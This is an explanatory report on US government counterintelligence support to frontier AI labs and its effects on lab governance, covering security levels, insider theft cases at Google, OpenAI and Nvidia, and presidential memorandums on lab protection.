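# State Counterintelligence Support to Private AI Labs and Its Effects on Lab Governance

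## What counterintelligence is and how AI labs are governed

State counterintelligence support to AI labs is the help governments give private AI developers against foreign spies. These developers are the frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This help ranges from warnings about who is trying to recruit the labs' staff to background checks that only a government can carry out. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that conducts electronic spying and defends classified networks, said that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" AI companies and that it was working with the labs against those services, according to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026).

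State counterintelligence support affects lab governance, meaning the rules, bodies and people that determine what a lab builds, publishes and refuses to do, and to whom it answers. Security affects hiring, publication and the handling of internal dissent, which labs have so far mostly decided for themselves.

Counterintelligence is work to detect, prevent and disrupt spying, recruitment and sabotage by foreign intelligence services. Executive Order 12333, which governs the American intelligence agencies, also includes deceiving and exploiting those services in its definition, so an officer who finds a spy may want to use the spy for a while before stopping them.

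Counterintelligence differs from cybersecurity, law enforcement and export control, though it is easy to confuse with them. Suppose a foreign service pays an engineer at a lab to describe a training method over dinner. The lab's cybersecurity team, which protects computers and networks against all intruders, would probably see nothing because no computer was involved. Police and prosecutors would want an arrest and evidence that will stand up in court, while a counterintelligence officer may prefer to watch the engineer for months to learn who is paying. Export control is a licensing system for technology that goes abroad or to foreign nationals at home, and it binds the lab whether or not any spy is targeting it.

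On the American side the field is crowded. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from June 2026 by an organization that places technical experts in federal offices, lists well over a dozen offices with some share of AI security. Four bodies matter most for protecting labs from spies:

- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads counterintelligence inside the United States and investigates cyber intrusions.
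- The NSA's AI Security Center works with companies on securing AI systems, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told it to build partnerships with willing labs.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and sets priorities for collecting and analyzing information about foreign AI.
- The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, runs most federal background investigations and oversees security at contractors that hold classified information.

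### What a foreign service would want

The most obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the nonprofit research organization RAND, concentrated on them because a thief who gets them avoids nearly all of the expense of developing the model. Estimates at the time put the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent for every 750 words or so. The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. However, the files are huge, which makes copying them easier to notice, and most employees can do their jobs through an interface that never exposes them.

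Algorithmic insights are harder to guard than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stealing a training method can help a rival more than stealing one model's weights, because the method can improve every model the rival trains afterwards if it has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short enough to pass on in conversation. Participants in the study's workshop thought the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through a chat at a party.

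An intelligence service would also want to know what a lab will train next, where it will build, how it guards its sites and what it has told its own government. A cooperative employee would be the most valuable source, since a person can keep answering questions long after a stolen document is out of date.

This is why people count as a way in alongside computers. The 2024 RAND study lists 38 routes to the weights, including bribery, extortion and planting a candidate in a lab's hiring process. The 2026 study lists 44 routes to a lab's insights, adding approaches to former employees and elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone who may not notice. The twenty experts who took part in that study consistently named human intelligence gathering as their top concern. Much of what they feared was carelessness, such as revealing a little too much in a conference talk, rather than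 deliberate betrayal.

These are expert judgments, not incident counts. The 32 experts RAND interviewed for the 2024 study agreed that insiders were a serious risk but differed widely on how feasible particular human-intelligence methods were. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls people "some of the most common threat vectors", also without giving figures.

Some of the losses AI labs face don't involve a spy. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian networks, warned that AI companies based in China were training their own models on the outputs of American ones, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. A lab's own customers can use this technique, called distillation, which makes it a borderline case for counterintelligence, though the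 same agencies have taken it up.

### How well the labs are defended

RAND's 2024 study also introduced the scale the field usually uses, which has five security levels, each matched to a stronger attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop a professional hacker looking for an easy target. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates, which RAND pictures as ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million, as well as insiders with far fewer resources. Level 4 is meant to stop the standard operations of leading intelligence services, each with a hundred people, a year and up to $10 million. The most capable states can run more than a hundred of these operations a year. Level 5 is meant to stop such a state's few highest-priority operations, each with several years, up to $1 billion and about 1,000 specialists whose skills are years ahead of anything public. RAND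 says a level 4 system "can likely" thwart most of its attackers, but only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) stated in September 2024 that no company met level 3. By 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on what labs should do about their security, put the frontier companies at roughly that level. The newest assessment comes from a *Financial Times* story of December 4, 2026 about security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarizes the same story as placing both below it.

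That small discrepancy matters because protection against insiders begins only at level 3; RAND's threat model for level 2 excludes them. A lab just below level 3 might stop a good hacker and still lose its weights to a disgruntled employee. An employee whom a foreign service has recruited, paid and trained is presumably even harder to stop, and belongs with the attackers of level 4 or 5.

All of this rests on anonymous accounts and outside estimates. The labs' own statements aren't conclusive either, since a company can adopt a scale of security levels without adopting the protections that go with it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, for example, that Google DeepMind aligns its security levels with RAND's goals and principles but explicitly not with the specific measures RAND lists.

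Most people who have studied the question doubt that AI labs could reach higher security levels alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 4 and 5 to reshape how a lab works, with isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They think labs may be unable to put some of these measures in place without government help. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which is meant to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029, includes requirements that approximate government capabilities because private methods may fall short. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that threats from states exceed what any single company can handle. Nevo adds that a company bears only part of the harm when someone steals or tampers with its model, and that it falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on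 security.

The argument seems sound, but it has had less independent testing than one would expect from the number of publications. Sella Nevo wrote the *Sprint* essay and co-wrote both RAND studies and *AI Security Priorities*. Three of that last paper's authors work for Irregular, a security firm that sells services to labs and governments, and they disclose that the firm could profit from the recommendations.

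### Who decides inside a lab

The chief executive and senior managers decide day to day what to train, what to publish, when to release a model and whom to hire. They also run security and have begun to recruit security staff from the intelligence agencies. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). These hires may bring some of the state's habits into a lab even if the lab has no agreement with any agency.

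A board oversees the executives and can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public's interests along with those of shareholders. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that this gives boards room to spend on security research even at some cost to investors, and warns that a stock market listing would put the form under more pressure. Ownership differs from lab to lab. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, held 26 percent of OpenAI's business at the time of that essay, while Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and answers to Alphabet's management.

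Employees and investors can influence an AI lab's decisions beyond their formal authority. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after nearly all of the staff threatened to leave and major investors pressed for his return. Researchers with rare skills have this influence because they can find work elsewhere, so a lab that adopts security measures they dislike risks losing them.

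Several labs also have safety committees, and most publish a safety framework, which specifies the safeguards that apply once a model reaches a given level of capability. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach its "Critical" threshold, even if the company never releases them. Google DeepMind's framework recommends level 4 security for models that can automate a certain amount of AI research, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. Each lab sets its own level of protection, partly by looking at what its rivals do, and can rewrite its framework later.

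Outside evaluators, who test models or review a lab's safety practices, can influence a lab but have no authority over it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its governance, and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its work with external testers. It gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A bad grade embarrasses a company but can't stop a release. Evaluators need confidential material to look deeper, and they depend on the lab for access to it.

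### Protector, customer and regulator

Discussions of governments and AI labs often conflate the state's roles as protector, customer, and regulator. As protector, the state offers help against an outside threat, and the lab can decline it. As customer, it buys the lab's products and can write security conditions into the contract, which the lab can avoid by giving up the sale. As regulator, it makes binding rules and penalizes violations. Here, "state support" means only the help the state offers as protector.

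Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, don't use these three words, but three of their four options for improving lab security fit them fairly well. (The remaining one is certification by industry itself.) Drawing on interviews and on seven existing security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, they compared what each option would achieve:

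| Relation | Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protector | Voluntary sharing of intelligence, testing and vetting | Low | Low | Low |
| Customer | Authorization to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Regulator | Standards that government enforces by law | High | High | High |

The ratings are judgments about programs that mostly don't exist yet. If the ratings are roughly right, the arrangement labs find easiest to accept is also the one that secures them least, so a government that starts by protecting labs will have a continuing reason to expand its role beyond protection. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) already call for this in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, arguing that Washington must treat lab security as a national security responsibility and no longer as a private business decision.

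In practice, one agency can hold two of these positions at once. The NSA's AI Security Center offers labs help, while a June 2026 executive order has the NSA's director decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", the class the government wants to see before release. Horizon notes that OpenAI and others objected to having an intelligence agency evaluate models and wanted a civilian agency to do it. Because labs take part voluntarily, the NSA's role falls short of regulation. The Commerce Department went further, also in June 2026, when it used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model.

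A lab may give up nothing by accepting some kinds of protection. A briefing about a phishing campaign, for example, creates no duty to act. But an agency that helps vet staff needs a standard for who is trustworthy, and one that helps secure a building will learn a good deal about what goes on inside. In Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026), Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, said that some frontier companies might not want the kind of governance that oversees traditional defense companies. It is not yet clear that they can have the protection without that governance.

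## Spying and theft by insiders at AI companies

Few cases of insiders spying on AI companies or stealing from them are public. Two have substantial court evidence. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing designs for the company's AI supercomputers, and a former OpenAI engineer awaits trial on a charge of bugging an executive meeting room. There is much less evidence for the other reports, which concern false job applicants, the stalking of employees and a chief executive's affair. Nobody has proved in any of these cases that a foreign state directed an insider.

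### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei (Leon) Ding is a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal account on Google's cloud service, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

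The pages described the infrastructure on which Google trains and runs large models: its custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card it designed, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department's account mentions neither model weights nor training methods. But some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

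Ding was building a career in China while he worked for Google. Around June 2022 he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was acting as chief executive of his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a Shanghai "talent plan", a government program that recruits experts, and wrote that he would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards.

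Google detected the copying, reported it and testified at the trial, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. But the uploads had gone on for about eleven months, and eight months after they ended, Ding could still download everything he had taken.

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The theft counts required no link to a government. For economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Before the trial, Ding argued that the charge couldn't apply because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft, but Judge Vince Chhabria found that the statute didn't require this, Courthouse News reported. So even a conviction that held up would have shown only that Ding meant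 to help China's government or knew he would, not that he worked for it.

The jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts after an 11-day trial. To connect him to the Chinese state, prosecutors used his talent-plan application, investor presentations in which he cited China's national AI policies, and evidence that he hoped to work with two entities controlled by the Chinese government. Judge Chhabria called the espionage finding a "real stretch", according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. On August 20, 2026, he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes his ruling, which described the theft shown at trial as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". He didn't think it proved collusion with Beijing.

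Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

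On October 19 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities, including the company Ding founded and MiraclePlus, which invests in Chinese start-ups, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Like the theft counts, it does not require a government to have been involved.

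### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, an OpenAI team that searches for hidden microphones and cameras found a recording device in a conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. Someone had plugged it into a USB port on the back of the television and covered it with toilet paper. The FBI said executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to statements quoted in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026).

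The FBI accuses Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, of planting the device about two days earlier. Alfozan worked at Meta for five years before joining OpenAI in July 2025, and described himself online as an engineering lead on its platform for AI agents. According to the criminal complaint, as summarized in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), he was not authorized to enter the room, but office cameras recorded him near it about six times in September.

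Investigators also allege that he used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives meet, and used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build and install recorders and encrypt the recordings. After the sweep, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and on October 5 it filmed him going in and checking behind the television. At about the same time, he allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder in another room.

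OpenAI fired Alfozan on October 9, and the FBI arrested him the same day. The company had agreed on the timing with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. In the meantime, it had put him on leave, cut off his network access and barred him from parts of the office. Forlini calls his return to the room a breakdown in security, and it may have been, but OpenAI had already removed the device and installed a camera. The visit therefore did the company little harm and gave investigators some of their clearest evidence. It's unclear whether anyone intended that result.

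According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Alfozan is charged only with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, an offense with a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors did not explain in the complaint why he wanted the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, and his trial begins on January 20, 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

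The suggestion of a Saudi connection comes from prosecutors' memo asking the court to keep Alfozan in jail, as described in ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Through 2025 and 2026, prosecutors wrote, he exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors take as agreement. He also said he would stay at OpenAI until his stock vested.

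Alfozan was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket on October 12 for parental leave. A note called "Riyadh tasks" listed things to arrange there, including an apartment and a job for his wife. Prosecutors also said that the Saudi government had paid for his wife and son's original tickets, and that after those flights fell through, a member of the Saudi military booked them on another flight. His lawyers say that the service member is an in-law of his wife and that she left because of a visa problem, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*.

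Because of this, Judge Alex Tse at first held Alfozan without bail as a flight risk, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported. On November 24, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. In the motion for release, the defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume the investigation was complete.

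If the allegations are true, at least two explanations are possible. Saudi officials may have wanted to listen in on OpenAI's executives and found an employee willing to help. Or an engineer about to take a job abroad may have wanted to arrive with something valuable, without anyone in Riyadh asking for it. The messages prosecutors quoted are about a job, not a recorder.

The equipment doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI described a sophisticated device with advanced encryption and a hard-to-detect way of sending out data. But the device in the FBI's photograph carries the brand of Seeed Studio, a company that sells parts to electronics hobbyists, and a trained agent presumably wouldn't need a chatbot's advice on how to build it.

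### Applicants, stalking and the Nvidia affair

Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, that people using false identities had applied for jobs at the company and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join, according to Constantin. Companies list as many risks as they can think of in such documents, since investors may sue over any they leave out. The warning doesn't establish that any of these applicants were hired, and an applicant with a false name might work for a foreign service or might just want a salary.

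Constantin mentions a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for American defense and intelligence agencies. The accused is an outsider, so the case may show interest in Palantir's employees, but it doesn't establish that any of them betrayed the company or that a government was involved.

The Nvidia case involves the most direct allegation of state involvement. In early November 2026, Jensen Huang, who co-founded the chipmaker and led it until the scandal, admitted to a romantic affair with Alice Huang, an executive at a company called Megaspeed. US officials believe that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her and that she was passing information to Beijing, according to reports that Ma (2026) summarizes in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*. China has denied any espionage. Nvidia's board opened an investigation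 but doesn't think the affair compromised company secrets or national security.

Even if the officials are right, the suspected agent was not an Nvidia employee. The insider was the target, which is still a problem for a company's security staff but a different one from catching a thief. The Next Web notes that Taiwanese prosecutors have separately detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, but that case concerns suspected evasion of export controls rather than theft of company secrets.

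### Motives and state direction

These cases fall under four headings by motive:

| Motive | Cases | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State direction | None proved | US officials allege it of Alice Huang, who did not work for Nvidia |
| Personal gain or a move to a rival | Ding | Seven theft convictions, under appeal |
| Carelessness | Possibly Jensen Huang | Nvidia's board doesn't believe that secrets were lost |
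| Unknown | Alfozan, Anthropic's false applicants, the Palantir stalking | Criminal charges or a company's own statement |

So state direction has not been proven in any case at an AI company, though it has been in the wider technology industry. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* accused the three men of getting private information from the accounts of certain Twitter users and providing it to Saudi representatives. One of the former employees, Ahmad Abouammo, was convicted of acting as an agent of a foreign government and of money laundering but acquitted on five of the fraud counts, according to the department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*.

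Prosecutors can prove such a connection, as the Twitter case shows, and they usually do it with communications, payments or a documented relationship. Their evidence of one in Ding's case was his ambitions and an application form. In Alfozan's case they have described communications and plane tickets, but so far nothing that connects either to the recorder.

Personal gain and a move to a rival share a row because they are hard to separate. Ding wanted to run a company, and using his employer's designs was the quickest way to start one. Something similar seems to happen at universities. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an association of people and companies in the intelligence business, published *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* in 2025. The paper repeatedly warns about foreign campaigns, but it attributes most theft of research from American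 universities to opportunities for professional gain within China's academic system.

INSA would probably say, with some justification, that state direction is too strict a test. A government that rewards people for bringing technology home will get stolen technology even if it never tells anyone to steal it, and the company's loss is the same either way. INSA holds that the Chinese government and Chinese universities encourage research theft in roughly this way.

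But the difference matters for defense, because a security team that looks for secret meetings and foreign handlers could easily miss someone like Ding, who had no proven handler. A company could in principle discover his two outside business ties and the growing number of company files in his personal account without help from an intelligence agency.

Carelessness is almost absent from the record, although the experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study worried about it a good deal. This is unsurprising, because saying too much at a conference is rarely a crime and so rarely leads to an indictment, and the person who did it may never realize it.

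### How far to trust the record

A count of known cases surely understates spying, because successful spying tends to leave no public trace. The people in the two main cases don't look like professionals. Ding kept what he took on his employer's cloud service, and Alfozan, if the FBI is right, left a spare recorder in a bag with his own identification. A more careful agent could remember what colleagues said and repeat it on a trip abroad, leaving no device for a sweep to find and no upload in the logs.

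Agencies and companies have additional reasons to keep cases that involve a state out of court. An agency may want to keep watching the spy, and it may not want to reveal in a trial how it found out. The company gains little by announcing that a foreign intelligence service got inside.

The lack of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that the labs are free of state-run agents, since a few competent agents would probably produce about as many proven cases as no agents at all. It is somewhat better evidence against many clumsy agents, because at least one of them would probably have made a mistake by now that prosecutors could use.

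People who gain from alarm have the opposite bias. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, began his testimony to the House intelligence committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, by imagining a war over Taiwan in which China uses a frontier model stolen from an American lab. He added that "pieces" of each scenario he described had already happened. He cited Ding's insider case, including the economic-espionage verdict, which no longer stands, and the material in that case wasn't a model. Feith used the case to argue for a lasting security agreement between the government and the labs.

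INSA warns of "wholesale theft" and a rapidly accelerating campaign. The largest number it cites is 865, from a review of cases of Chinese espionage, economic espionage and illegal technology exports, but the review doesn't show how many involved insiders at AI companies. The association also recommends new federal money for security programs and certification by third parties, which would presumably mean business for some of its members. Officials have budgets and careers to consider too. The warnings could still be right, and some of the people giving them have seen classified evidence. But given these interests, a warning from someone in the security business should count for less than a case whose evidence others can examine.

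The record also depends on whom prosecutors choose to charge. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case against Ding if it had involved a country other than China, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. That worry had a precedent in the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that began in 2018. Under the initiative, prosecutors accused Anming Hu, a physicist at the University of Tennessee, of hiding his ties to a Beijing university while NASA was funding his research. Hu was the twelfth professor of Chinese origin or descent charged under the initiative and the first to go on trial. CSET's *Professor acquittal* recounts that a judge acquitted him of six federal charges in an opinion that exposed the weakness of the FBI's case.

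If investigators look hardest at people with ties to China, they will find most of their cases among them, and those cases will then seem to justify the search. OpenAI's discovery is useful partly because it came from sweeping a room for devices, which would have turned up a recorder no matter who had planted it.

The public cases show that insiders can take valuable material and that a company may notice late, but not how often foreign services are behind it. For that, lab managers have to rely on expert judgment or on what intelligence agencies choose to tell them, and they can rarely check the agencies' claims.

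### What the labs have done themselves

The labs are spending heavily to counter the threat anyway. Ma cites figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by the middle of November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

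Hiring has risen fast from a low base, but the labs are far from matching a state. Anthropic and OpenAI together hired 55 people for this work in 2026, while RAND's model of a single standard operation by a leading intelligence service includes a hundred people. The hiring counts don't show how many people have left or how large the teams are.

Some of the new staff monitor their own colleagues. Anthropic has recruited from the American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, according to a *Financial Times* article cited by Constantin. The company told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In August 2025 OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent almost 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. Former intelligence officials also sit on OpenAI's board and on a council that advises Anthropic.

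The labs have also restricted access within their offices. OpenAI has put up "tented spaces" and turnstiles to close off parts of its premises, and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta has given its Superintelligence Lab a building in Menlo Park that is closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Compartmentalization limits each person to the information their task requires. It reduces what one disloyal employee can take, but only if the barriers work. Alfozan had no right to be in the executives' conference room, and the FBI alleges he got in at least twice, the second time after OpenAI had begun restricting his access. The sweep worked better, finding the device about two days after he allegedly planted it.

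Insider-risk teams will also find employees who share information for reasons unrelated to foreign intelligence services. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 over what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information, a dispute about disclosure rather than spying.

Executives are harder to watch than engineers because the security staff ultimately work for them. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, says an approach to an executive may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and rarely starts with a request for secrets. By the time a security officer objects, the executive may be too emotionally involved to listen. O'Neill recommends giving other people a way to intervene when the boss won't. In a lab, those people would probably have to be the board, which doesn't normally read security reports.

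Even a well-run security team has limited information. OpenAI found the recorder itself, and the FBI investigated and made an arrest. In the Nvidia affair, however, the suspicion reportedly came from American surveillance, and the intelligence agencies raised alarms about the relationship while Jensen Huang still had access to the president and senior officials. Nvidia's own security staff might have noticed an affair, but it's hard to see how they could have learned whether Alice Huang was reporting to Beijing.

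## What governments offer the labs and how it reaches them

Usually only a government can find out that a foreign intelligence service has targeted a particular engineer at an AI lab. Presidents Joe Biden, in October 2024, and Donald Trump, in June 2026, told US intelligence agencies to help with such threats. Trump was more specific about the help, but by early December 2026 neither the agencies nor the labs had made public any agreement under his instructions.

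### The two memorandums

In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), Biden made it government policy to protect the AI work of companies, universities and civil society groups from foreign intelligence threats, and to give them "appropriate Government assistance" where necessary. The memorandum says other states "almost certainly" want to acquire American AI advances for their own security purposes. It lists research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced hacking as methods such states have used before.

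Biden didn't define the assistance, and most of the tasks with deadlines were internal to the government. Within 90 days, White House staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to review the country's intelligence priorities to help agencies better identify threats to AI and chipmaking. Within 180 days, the same office was to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise them. This work could still have helped the labs, since agencies can warn them only about threats they collect information on. But the first deadline fell on January 22, 2025, two days after Biden left office.

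On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about getting AI into the military and the intelligence agencies. Section 4(c), which covers help for labs, gives four officials 120 days to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. They are the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA, who is to work through the agency's AI Security Center.

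The officials must develop partnerships, but a company can decline one without breaking any rule. A "willing" company isn't guaranteed help, however. Section 4(c) lists what partnerships "may" include, so officials can leave out any item. The memorandum's closing provisions also make everything depend on available money and rule out any right that a company could enforce in court. A lab deciding whether to take part must also consider that the government may be its customer. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

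The FBI has no role in section 4(c), although Trump addressed the memorandum to its director among others. It can still investigate and brief companies under its existing powers. But the orders to build partnerships go mostly to officials who learn what foreign services are planning, not to the agency that can investigate an employee in San Francisco. Section 4(c) requires agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has no role in section 4(c) either, and Geller reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) that in October it was also absent from the task force's security project.

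Trump also dropped two policies that Biden had included alongside protection. Biden had called it a national security priority to bring foreign AI experts to the United States, with appropriate vetting, but NSPM-11 has no provision on foreign talent. Biden had also made the AI Safety Institute, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, the labs' main government contact for voluntary testing. Trump didn't address NSPM-11 to the Commerce Department.

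Neither memorandum is a statute. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes NSPM-11, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, as part of an effort to make AI policy through executive action. A later president could replace it as easily as Trump replaced Biden's, so a lab has a reason not to make its security depend on help that may end.

### The help on the list

Threat intelligence is listed first in section 4(c), and some labs were already receiving it before either memorandum. In September 2024 the head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center told The Washington Times (2024) that the center, which had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies, was forming a smaller number of partnerships with frontier AI companies. The center wanted to tell those companies what the agency knew about states targeting AI so that they could disrupt the activity themselves.

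This support is more useful when the agency can be specific. A lab's security team already knows that recruiters use professional networking sites, so it would benefit far more from the name of a front company or a list of false profiles. An executive order of June 2026 also proposed a clearinghouse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* compares it to an earlier plan for a center where companies and agencies would share information about AI-related cyber threats. A channel with many members suits technical warnings, such as the address of a malicious server, but not suspicions about a named engineer.

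Governments also offer joint red-team exercises, in which people play the attacker to find weaknesses. The NSA regularly breaks into foreign networks, so it can probably imitate a hostile service better than a commercial tester can. For the exercise to be realistic, the lab has to let the agency's staff see much of its systems. The agency wants access for other reasons too. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August that the NSA was taking a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing models, and that the agency's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part.

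Section 4(c) also mentions "assisting with personnel vetting" without explaining it. Officials might only advise a lab on what to ask applicants. They might also check names against intelligence files that private background-check companies can't see, and give the lab a warning or a yes or no. Or they might sponsor security clearances, which make a person eligible to see classified information. A lab that gets only a yes or no can't tell whether a rejection was based on a payment from a foreign intelligence service or on where the applicant's cousin works.

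Joint research is for security problems that companies can't solve alone. Tamper-resistant hardware to hold model weights is a plausible candidate. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it the eighth most important project in AI security.

Cloud companies would also have to accept the offer to improve the physical and digital security of data centers, because labs rent much of their computing from them. Feith told the House intelligence committee that the danger extends to the power equipment in these buildings, because an adversary with remote access to enough batteries and inverters could destabilize the grid. He cited a routine fault in Northern Virginia that caused data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts to switch to backup power within a short time. The fault caused no blackout, but voltage and frequency swung across the eastern United States.

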